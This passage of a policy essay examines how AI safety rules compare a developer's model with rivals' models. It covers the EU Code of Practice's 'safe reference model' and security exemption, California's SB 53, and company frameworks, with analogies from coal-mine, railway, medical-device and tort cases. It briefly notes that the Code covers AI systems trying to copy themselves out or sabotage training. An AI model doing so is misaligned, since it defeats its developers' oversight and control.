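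This looks like a limit on absolute risk, because the company estimates the harm from its own model rather than the difference from a baseline. Like other limits on individual developers, it doesn't cap the total risk from all of them. Each company also writes its own criteria.

The company has to defend those criteria to the Commission's AI Office. The Office receives the company's safety framework without redactions, and normally a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. In the report, the company must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. A company that relied on a rival's weak safeguards would therefore have to tell the Office. It would also have to list an improvement in the rival's safeguards as one of those conditions, which OpenAI's competitor clause doesn't require.

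The report must also cover ways the model changes the risk for everyone, such as a training method that makes it much easier to build powerful models on scattered computers. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office the relevant information about these effects, but not to estimate them. Anthropic's February risk report didn't include such an estimate.

### Five ways the rules use other companies' models

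The AI Act and the Code refer to other models or developers in several places, with very different effects.

| Where | Point of comparison | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the AI Act | The most advanced models | Only models that match or exceed them carry the special duties |
| Risk analysis | Other models on the market | More evidence to consider |
| "Similarly safe or safer" models | A model whose risk is acceptable | Less outside testing and reporting |
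| Security | A more capable open-weight model | No duty under the Code to protect the weights |
| "State of the art" | The most advanced methods in the field | A higher standard to meet |

The scope of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties depends on rivals' models, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. To make this workable, it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such capabilities. The experts who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise it, or to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

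Regulators with few staff have good reason to concentrate on the frontier. But a model could then fall outside the rules because rivals had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before. In the earlier biological weapons example, the developer's new model gave a misuser a 6.5 percent chance of success. If rivals later sold models that gave him a 10 percent chance, the developer's model might no longer count as advanced, but it would still give him a 6.5 percent chance.

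The Code's rule on the state of the art works in the opposite direction. A signatory's framework, tests and risk estimates must use methods that are at least state of the art, unless simpler methods can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If one company invents a much better test for dangerous abilities, the others will eventually have to match it. Anthropic has promised only to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, and only at similar or lower cost. The Code requires only that filters and other safety measures be "appropriate", which need not mean state of the art, so it puts more pressure on companies to measure risk well than to reduce it.

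### "Similarly safe or safer"

The Code's drafters intended to ask less of a company whose new model resembled an existing one, provided the existing one was safe. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories recognised that they might need less comprehensive measures for a model that would probably behave like models "already deployed safely", with appropriate safeguards in place. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had companies take "safe originator models" into account when they analysed risk.

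The final version calls the existing model a "safe reference model". It must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report on it.
- The company using it as a reference knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

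The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it raises no materially different danger, scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model meets the standard for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. The company must justify the comparison to the AI Office, and it must still judge the new model's risk acceptable.

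This is nearly the reverse of the safeguard argument, in which a rival's model is useful to the developer because it is dangerous. A weakly guarded model that could help someone make a biological weapon should fail the third condition, even if it was on sale before the Code existed. The shortcut will mostly help companies that release smaller or cheaper versions of their own models, since the Code assumes that a company knows enough about those. To learn enough about a rival's closed model, a company would normally need the rival's cooperation.

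The conditions also guard against the slow drift that Williams and colleagues describe. A company can ignore a small increase in ability only if it produces no material increase in risk. A model that used the shortcut has arguably not been through the full assessment, and if so, it could not serve as the reference for the next model. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

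### The exception for security

The Code contains one true competitor baseline, in its security commitment. A company normally has to protect its model's weights against theft by at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model.

The exemption presumably exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model when he can download a better one. It is narrower than Google DeepMind's competitor clause, which also covers closed models with weaker security and applies when the models are about equally capable. The exemption would rarely help a company with its newest model, because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by several months on cyber tasks. A frontier model would normally need protection for at least that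 long.

One weakness of the exemption is that "capabilities" could mean overall ability or each dangerous ability separately. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open-weight one at programming and most other tasks, but better at designing pathogens. If overall ability counts, the company could stop protecting the closed model, even though it is the one a terrorist would most want to steal. The Code's instruction to interpret its provisions in light of their purpose favours comparing each dangerous ability separately.

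The other weakness is that an exempt company no longer has to take the security measures written to prevent loss of control. The security commitment also covers AI systems that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its training, and a better open-weight model elsewhere does not prevent either. The company must still keep the risk of losing control acceptable under the rest of the Code.

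The AI Office may also find the security exemption harder to check, because the Code specifically requires a written justification from a company that calls its model "similarly safe or safer", but not from one that claims the exemption.

### Whether the Code allows the safeguard argument

Most of the safeguards in this dispute are filters, access limits and monitoring, which the Code treats as safety measures rather than security measures. Williams and colleagues concluded that comparison with open-weight models appears permissible for security risks, but found it less clear whether a company may compare itself with competitors for safety risks.

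A company that wanted to compare its model with rivals' could point to its freedom to write its own criteria. The tiers must describe capabilities, but they may also include estimates of risk and "other suitable metrics". The Code describes the danger from biological weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", but it specifies no baseline for measuring the change. If a rival's chatbot already helps novices, a company could argue that its own model lowers the barriers no further.

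The arguments on the other side are better. A company decides whether to proceed based on the risk from its own model, which can help an attacker whatever its rivals sell. The drafters wrote an exemption from security measures based on open-weight models but none from safety measures, which suggests that they didn't intend one for safety. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific evidence is incomplete, as evidence about a rival's safeguards usually is.

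These arguments don't fully rule out comparison with rivals. A company could accept that its model had reached a dangerous tier and still argue that weaker filters were "appropriate" because stricter ones would prevent little harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy also separated judging a model's danger from choosing its safeguards. The company would have to make this argument to the AI Office in writing, and the Office could settle the matter for everyone by issuing guidance.

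### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, so the baseline they measure risk against matters when they decide what to disclose. The law covers risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

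*California SB 53* (2025) does not count the risk from information that the public can get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, whether or not it is at the frontier. The risk from a new model's explanation of a dangerous laboratory step therefore doesn't count if a textbook explains the step about as clearly, but it does count if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

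A developer therefore can't use answers from rivals' models to claim that its own model's answers pose no catastrophic risk under the law. The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes the exclusion slightly differently, as covering information accessible without a frontier model. That wording would let a developer cite an older or smaller AI model, which the statute doesn't allow.

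In Alaga and Chen's terms, this is a pre-AI baseline, but it isn't fixed to a date. As more dangerous information appears in books and on websites, a model's answers can fall outside the law. Someone could also post instructions from a rival's chatbot online. It is unclear whether the source would then be the website or the chatbot, and a developer that cited the page would be relying indirectly on a rival's model.

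The exclusion applies only to information that people could also get elsewhere, such as from a textbook. A developer can't rely on it when an AI system breaks into a network by itself or escapes control.

Another exclusion covers harm caused by a frontier model combined with other software, if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. This could matter when attackers combine models, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In their test on flawed code, success was much rarer without the careful model, so that model would probably count as a material contributor, and its developer couldn't claim the exclusion by pointing to the other model.

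### What California leaves to the company

The definition determines which risks a company must address, but not how much risk it may accept. A company's framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which the company chooses. These provisions wouldn't stop it from including a clause that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, for any of the three kinds of danger. It would have to publish the clause and follow its conditions.

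An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by prohibiting the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Newsom vetoed it. *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* (2025) attributes the veto to pressure from industry and national Democratic leaders.

According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The audits would have helped outsiders check a developer's claim about its rivals. The state's Office of Emergency Services still receives summaries of companies' assessments of the risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

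The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law's transparency and reporting requirements. A single penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need a framework, although a company could commit several violations. The penalty would come after the company had relied on the comparison.

### Other laws and promises

New York's legislature at first took a stricter approach. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company could have argued that a risk was reasonable because rivals already created it, but the company would no longer have made the final decision. New York amended the act before finalising it in 2026, so the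 earlier wording shows what legislators wanted rather than what the law now requires.

Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits, in which an auditor could examine how a company established that a rival's safeguards were weaker. Under California's law, perhaps nobody outside the company can do this.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a federal law that lets agencies set and enforce minimum standards. The agencies could draw those standards from the best practices companies have already adopted. Regulators would then still compare each company with its rivals, but they would use the most careful companies as the baseline.

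Governments have also relied on promises. Companies at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises made no exception for companies whose rivals are careless, but each company defined "intolerable" for itself, and no regulator enforces the promises.

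Anthropic still lists its Responsible Scaling Policy among the ways it meets the Seoul commitments. The policy's current version is hard to reconcile with those commitments, because it lets the company go ahead at a high level of risk if it explains why, partly by comparison with rivals. Anthropic could reply that a risk rivals make unavoidable isn't "intolerable" when the alternative is worse, but then its commitments would depend on what rivals do.

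In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, took a more favourable view of comparison for open-weight models. It used marginal risk to decide whether such models needed special restrictions, and recommended monitoring them instead. The agency wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other technology with similar risks and benefits. But it also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems didn't make it wise to release an unsafe open model. The report predates today's models, so its judgment about restrictions is mainly of historical interest.

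Two more recent documents leave the choice of baseline open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't recommend policy, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 gives no regulator the power to reject a company's comparison with its rivals.

### What the companies wrote for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety policy and a separate framework written to satisfy the law. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, it called its voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks. The Preparedness Framework still contains the competitor clause, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent.

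The document for regulators doesn't use one baseline throughout:

| Danger | Baseline in OpenAI's compliance document |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Public information and search engines for the lowest tier; tools available in 2021 for help to novices |
| Cyberattack | "Publicly available resources" for the lowest tier; none named for the higher tiers |
| Loss of control | Mostly the abilities of human experts |
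| Harmful manipulation | None yet |

As in the Preparedness Framework, the 2021 baseline excludes rivals' chatbots from the comparison when assessing help to novices. The cyber tiers are less clear. "Publicly available resources" could include a rival's model, particularly an open-weight one. OpenAI's next tier covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" for small groups of attackers, and a company could argue that a rival had already removed them. That argument is harder to make for the highest tier, which describes what the model can do without human help, such as attacking well-defended systems.

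The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The overall-risk condition in the competitor clause counts only harm on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document written for regulators sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If weaker filters made an attack that kills 200 people more likely, OpenAI could still meet the overall-risk condition, but it would have to count the added risk under the document written for regulators.

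The clause probably can't excuse a breach of the compliance document, but OpenAI can revise that document if it publishes material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. OpenAI uses the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test only to justify not updating a model's report, not to justify weaker safeguards.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, two months before it dropped the competitor clause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its description of the framework lists tiers of danger, safeguards, protection of model weights and responses to incidents, but not comparison with competitors. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it may go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it.

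Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyberattack and harmful manipulation, for which its voluntary policy has no thresholds. The framework matters most for cyberattacks by skilled groups, because that is where an open-weight rival can most easily make a developer's safeguards redundant.

In its voluntary policy, Anthropic makes promises about disclosure and approval that apply when it relies on its rivals' conduct. California probably couldn't penalise the company for breaking them, because Anthropic has named a different document as its framework under SB 53.

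## How courts and regulators outside AI have treated the same argument

Courts have had little chance to judge an AI developer's claim that its rivals would have created the same risk anyway. But for decades, judges and regulators have dealt with similar claims about coal mines, trains, hip implants, tugboats and asbestos.

### Coal that someone else would burn

Mining companies often argue that refusing them a new mine won't reduce carbon emissions, because their customers will burn coal from another mine instead. Lawyers call this market substitution, while opponents call it the drug dealer's defence, because a dealer can't escape conviction by saying someone else would have made the sale.

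In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, reviewed four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced 230 million tons of coal a year, about a fifth of the country's output. Burning that much coal releases about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide. US law required the Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the leases, to compare granting them with refusing them. The Bureau concluded that national emissions would be the same either way, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal if it refused.

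The court found no evidence in the Bureau's records that other mines could fill so large a gap at a comparable price. The Bureau itself had written that replacement coal would probably cost more. It had also relied on a government forecast in which coal consumption in 2030 was 16 percent lower if coal cost 52 percent more. The court called the assumption of perfect substitution irrational as well as unsupported, because power companies burn less coal when it becomes more expensive.

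Substitution can be large without being perfect. Suppose that losing the two mines raised the price of coal by 10 percent, and that consumption responded to price in the same proportion as in the forecast. Americans would then burn about 3 percent less coal, a drop of some 35 million tons a year. Other mines would replace about 85 percent of the lost coal, but the leases would still add nearly 60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

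The court ordered the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining under three of them. The Bureau could legally have granted the leases even if it had admitted that they would raise emissions. E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review* described the ruling as the first major one by a federal appeals court to address perfect substitution directly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on environmental reviews, so a similar challenge might be harder to win today.

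The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) went further when Gloucester Resources sought permission for the Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales, which would have produced coking coal for steelmaking. The company argued that if Australia refused, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. It added that emissions might then rise, because Australian mines met some of the highest environmental standards in the world. This resembles the pace argument about careful AI developers.

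Chief Judge Brian Preston rejected the claim about standards for lack of evidence. Experts on both sides agreed that other Australian mines, existing or approved, could meet the demand, so production was unlikely to move abroad. He also found it was not certain that other countries would open new mines to replace this one. Many of them were tightening their climate policies, and a rich country's refusal of a mine might encourage them to refuse mines too.

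Preston's findings are hard to reconcile. He found that refusing Rocky Hill would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions, but it might prevent few if other Australian mines would supply the coal instead. His conclusion would have been better supported if he had estimated how much of the coal other mines would replace.

Preston's other reason, which doesn't depend on the coal market, is that an unacceptable environmental impact "does not become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might cause the same one. This is the most direct rejection of the argument in any of these cases, but it assumes that a judge can find the impact unacceptable before considering the alternatives. Anyone who agrees with Fischhoff and colleagues that people accept options rather than isolated risks would dispute that. The reasoning is also limited to "hypothetical" alternatives,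 and a rival's AI model that is already on sale is not hypothetical. Preston would have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social effects alone, so his climate reasoning was only an additional ground.

A Queensland court had reached the opposite result three years earlier. Hancock Coal wanted to build the Alpha mine, which would have produced about 30 million tonnes a year. Queensland's Land Court, which hears objections to mines, found that refusing it would not change global emissions because power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. The state's Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge in 2016. According to Zillmann, Kilvert and Thorpe, in *Alpha Coal Mine clears further hurdle as climate change challenge is dismissed*, all three judges agreed that one part of the mining law covered only harm from the mining operations themselves, not harm from burning the coal.

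The judges did not rule that substitution always justifies approving a mine. Two of them left open whether other parts of the law required the Land Court to consider emissions from burning the coal. The third, President Margaret McMurdo, thought that the environmental law did require this. But the Land Court had already considered those emissions and found that the mine would "not detrimentally affect" the global total, as quoted in The Guardian's *Climate change challenge to Gina Rinehart’s Alpha mine dismissed by court* (2016). The appeal judges could review only questions of law, so they could not revisit that finding of fact. Under McMurdo's reading, a mine could lose if objectors proved that it would raise global emissions.

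Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Coast and Country Association of Queensland Inc. v. Smith*, the refusal did not endorse the reasoning, but environmentalists could not expect to persuade Queensland courts that the environmental law required them to consider whether a new mine would raise global emissions.

In 2022, however, the Land Court recommended refusing another mine, proposed by Waratah Coal. Mondaq's *Qld Land Court recommends refusal of thermal coal mine* reports that the court rejected the company's argument that customers would otherwise burn lower-quality coal and emit more. Burning the mine's coal would release 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about half a percent of what the world could still emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court accepted that the mine alone would not make the difference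 between acceptable and unacceptable climate change, but still called its contribution meaningful.

Other decisions have mostly gone the same way. *Gloucester Resources case*, a case study of Preston's ruling, records that a New South Wales planning commission refused the large Bylong mine in September 2019 on similar climate reasoning. In 2024 England's High Court quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, partly because the government had wrongly accepted that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions.

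Except for Preston's remark about a hypothetical alternative, these judges treated substitution as a factual claim that needs evidence. The argument succeeded when a court had found as a fact that customers would burn the same amount of coal, and failed when an agency or company had only assumed it.

### Trains and hip implants

Regulators often let a company show that a new product is safe enough by comparing it with an existing one. GAMAB, the French "at least as good" principle, compares the overall safety of a new railway system with that of existing ones, so engineers can accept more of one danger if they reduce another enough. Suppose an existing metro line has 4 deaths from collisions and 6 from platform falls per billion journeys. A new line with 1 death from collisions and 8 from falls would pass, because its total is 9 rather than 10.

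European Union railway rules restrict which existing system an engineer may compare a new one against. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions to the new system. An old train that regulators would no longer approve therefore can't justify a new one. An independent body checks the assessment. Each new system has to be at least as safe as the best comparable one, so safety should not fall from one generation to the next.

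American regulation of medical devices uses a looser comparison. Since 1976, the maker of a moderate-risk device has usually been able to sell it after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device legally on the market, called its predicate. The two must have the same purpose, and if their technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, in a chain going back to devices that were sold before the 1976 law and that the FDA had never reviewed.

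Ardaugh and colleagues traced one such chain in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, starting with DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. Some were early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned by the end of the 1970s in favour of designs with plastic cups. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial.

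DePuy recalled the ASR XL hip in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Metal debris from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue in many patients. About 93,000 people worldwide had received the ASR XL or a related implant that DePuy recalled with it. In 2016 the FDA began requiring makers of metal-on-metal hips to prove directly that their products were safe and effective.

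Gradual drift, as in the earlier example of twelve AI releases, was only part of the problem with clearing medical devices by comparison. A device maker may cite several predicates (earlier devices used for comparison), each resembling the new device in a different respect, so the FDA can clear a combination of features that nobody has tested in patients. Also, if nobody established that the first device was safe, equivalence to it proves very little about the new one's safety.

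The main difference is that European railway rules require the comparator to be acceptable by today's standards, while American medical device rules mostly require it to have been legally on sale.

### Tugboats without radios

A developer sued for injuring someone might argue that it took the same precautions as everyone else in its industry. American courts have a well-known answer to that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

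In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tugs had taken shelter after receiving radio weather reports that predicted the storm. The two that continued had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply them, so the tugs' owner could say it had followed common practice.

Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, ruled against the tugs' owner. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts decide what care requires. Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, and supplying them would have avoided the loss. The four tugs that took shelter also showed that the precaution worked. The comparison with the few competitors that had radios therefore mattered more than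 the comparison with the many that did not.

Common practice still counts as evidence. A company that takes fewer precautions than its competitors will usually have trouble explaining why, and one that matches them can argue that nothing better was practical. In medical cases, American courts have traditionally let the profession's own practice largely determine what care a doctor owes. AI developers might ask for similar treatment, arguing that judges can't assess their technology. But frontier developers are still finding out which safeguards work, while doctors have long experience of which treatments are effective.

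The safeguard argument could still enter a negligence case through a test Hand proposed in a later tugboat case, in 1947. Under that test, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the earlier example of the criminal group, dropping strong safeguards added 0.3 percentage points to the risk if the group had a 90 percent chance of finding and using a rival's model. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of $30 million, so Hand's test would require the developer to keep them if they cost less than that. If the group were certain to use the rival's model instead, the safeguards would prevent nothing and the test would not require them.

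So *The T.J. Hooper* rules out the argument that a precaution is unnecessary because competitors don't take it. A developer could still argue that the precaution is useless because of what competitors do, but it would have to support that claim with evidence, as the mining companies did.

### Asbestos and several wrongdoers

To win compensation, a victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This "but-for" test works badly when several companies have done the same thing. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that he would have become ill without its dust. If a court accepted this argument from all five, none would have to pay, even though their dust together had killed him.

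Long before asbestos litigation, courts allowed liability for harm that might have happened anyway. In 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire might have done the same damage alone. When several causes would each have been enough to produce a harm, many American courts now treat each one as a cause.

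The best-known British asbestos case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), involved a slightly different problem. Arthur Fairchild died of mesothelioma after breathing asbestos dust at more than one workplace, and nobody could tell which exposure had started the cancer. If two companies had exposed him equally, each had a 50 percent chance of being responsible, which is not enough to show that it probably was. With four companies, the chance would be 25 percent, so each company would have a stronger defence as more of them broke the rules.

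The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the claims of Fairchild's widow and other victims. It held that a company that wrongfully and materially increased the risk of mesothelioma could be liable without proof that its own dust had caused the disease. Otherwise the duty to protect workers from asbestos would have had little force wherever more than one company broke it.

In 2006 the House of Lords ruled that each company owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can recover full damages from any one of the companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court applied the *Fairchild* rule to a company whose dust had raised a worker's risk by only about 18 percent above the background level. A company can therefore be fully liable for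 a disease that its own conduct probably did not cause.

If courts extended this approach to AI, a developer would gain little by showing that it added only slightly to the danger from its rivals. In the earlier biological weapons example, the new model raised a misuser's chance of success from 6 to 6.5 percent, a relative increase of about 8 percent. But British judges have applied the *Fairchild* rule narrowly, mainly to mesothelioma. Williams and colleagues think liability could also arise when several models help harm one person, as with fake sexual images, though they leave the full legal analysis to others.

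### Where the likenesses to AI hold and fail

| Practice | Who checks the comparison | Had anyone approved the comparator? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines | Courts and planning bodies, often with experts on both sides | Sometimes; existing mines had permits, but proposed foreign ones might not | Not in practice |
| European railways | An independent assessor | Yes, and it must still qualify | Operators can withdraw the train, but deaths are permanent |
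| American medical devices | The FDA, mainly from the maker's evidence | Not always | Surgeons can replace many implants, at some risk |
| Industry practice | A court, after the harm | Usually not | Only through compensation |
| Several asbestos exposures | A court, after the harm | No | Only through compensation |
| Frontier AI in the United States | Mostly the developer | No | A company can withdraw a closed model but not downloaded weights |

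The coal cases are closest to the participation and pace arguments, because they also depend on what a competitor would do after a refusal. They are less like the safeguard argument. A mine has to dig every extra ton, so replacement coal tends to cost more, but a rival AI developer can serve another customer for very little. Near-perfect substitution is therefore more plausible for an AI model than for coal, provided that the misuser knows of the rival's model and can use it. The difficulty of finding and running another model limits substitution as price does in the coal market, and a developer would need evidence of how difficult it is.

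An AI developer also has an advantage over a mining company, because nobody cross-examines its forecasts. In the Rocky Hill case, experts for the two sides disagreed about steel and coal demand, and a judge decided whom to believe. The EU's AI Office can question an AI company's reasoning in some cases, but outsiders who disagree with the company have no right to call their own experts.

The railway principle would suit AI if there were a good system to compare against. But a rival's model lacks the years of accident records that a metro line has, and no American authority has approved any frontier model as acceptably safe. The EU code's "safe reference model" comes closest to the railway principle, because the reference model must itself pose an acceptable risk.

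Competitor clauses resemble the American device rules more closely, since a rival's model can serve as a comparator because it is available. But the safeguard argument is looser than those rules. DePuy had to claim that its hip was as safe as its predicates, whereas a developer using the argument cites a rival's model because it is dangerous. The FDA also reviewed the hip before DePuy sold it, and British surgeons kept records that revealed its failures. Nobody keeps a comparable register of attacks and accidents involving AI models.

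The tugboat and asbestos cases apply most directly to lawsuits over accidents, such as harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice. They apply less well to misuse, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's deliberate crime. Victims of AI misuse might find it easier than asbestos victims did to identify whose product was involved, because a closed model's logs could show which company's system an attacker used. The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs when an attacker runs the model on his own computers.

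Both kinds of case also come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The threat of paying compensation deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. An attack that killed a million people would cost far more than any developer owns, so even if a court were certain to hold the developer liable, it couldn't make the developer pay in full.
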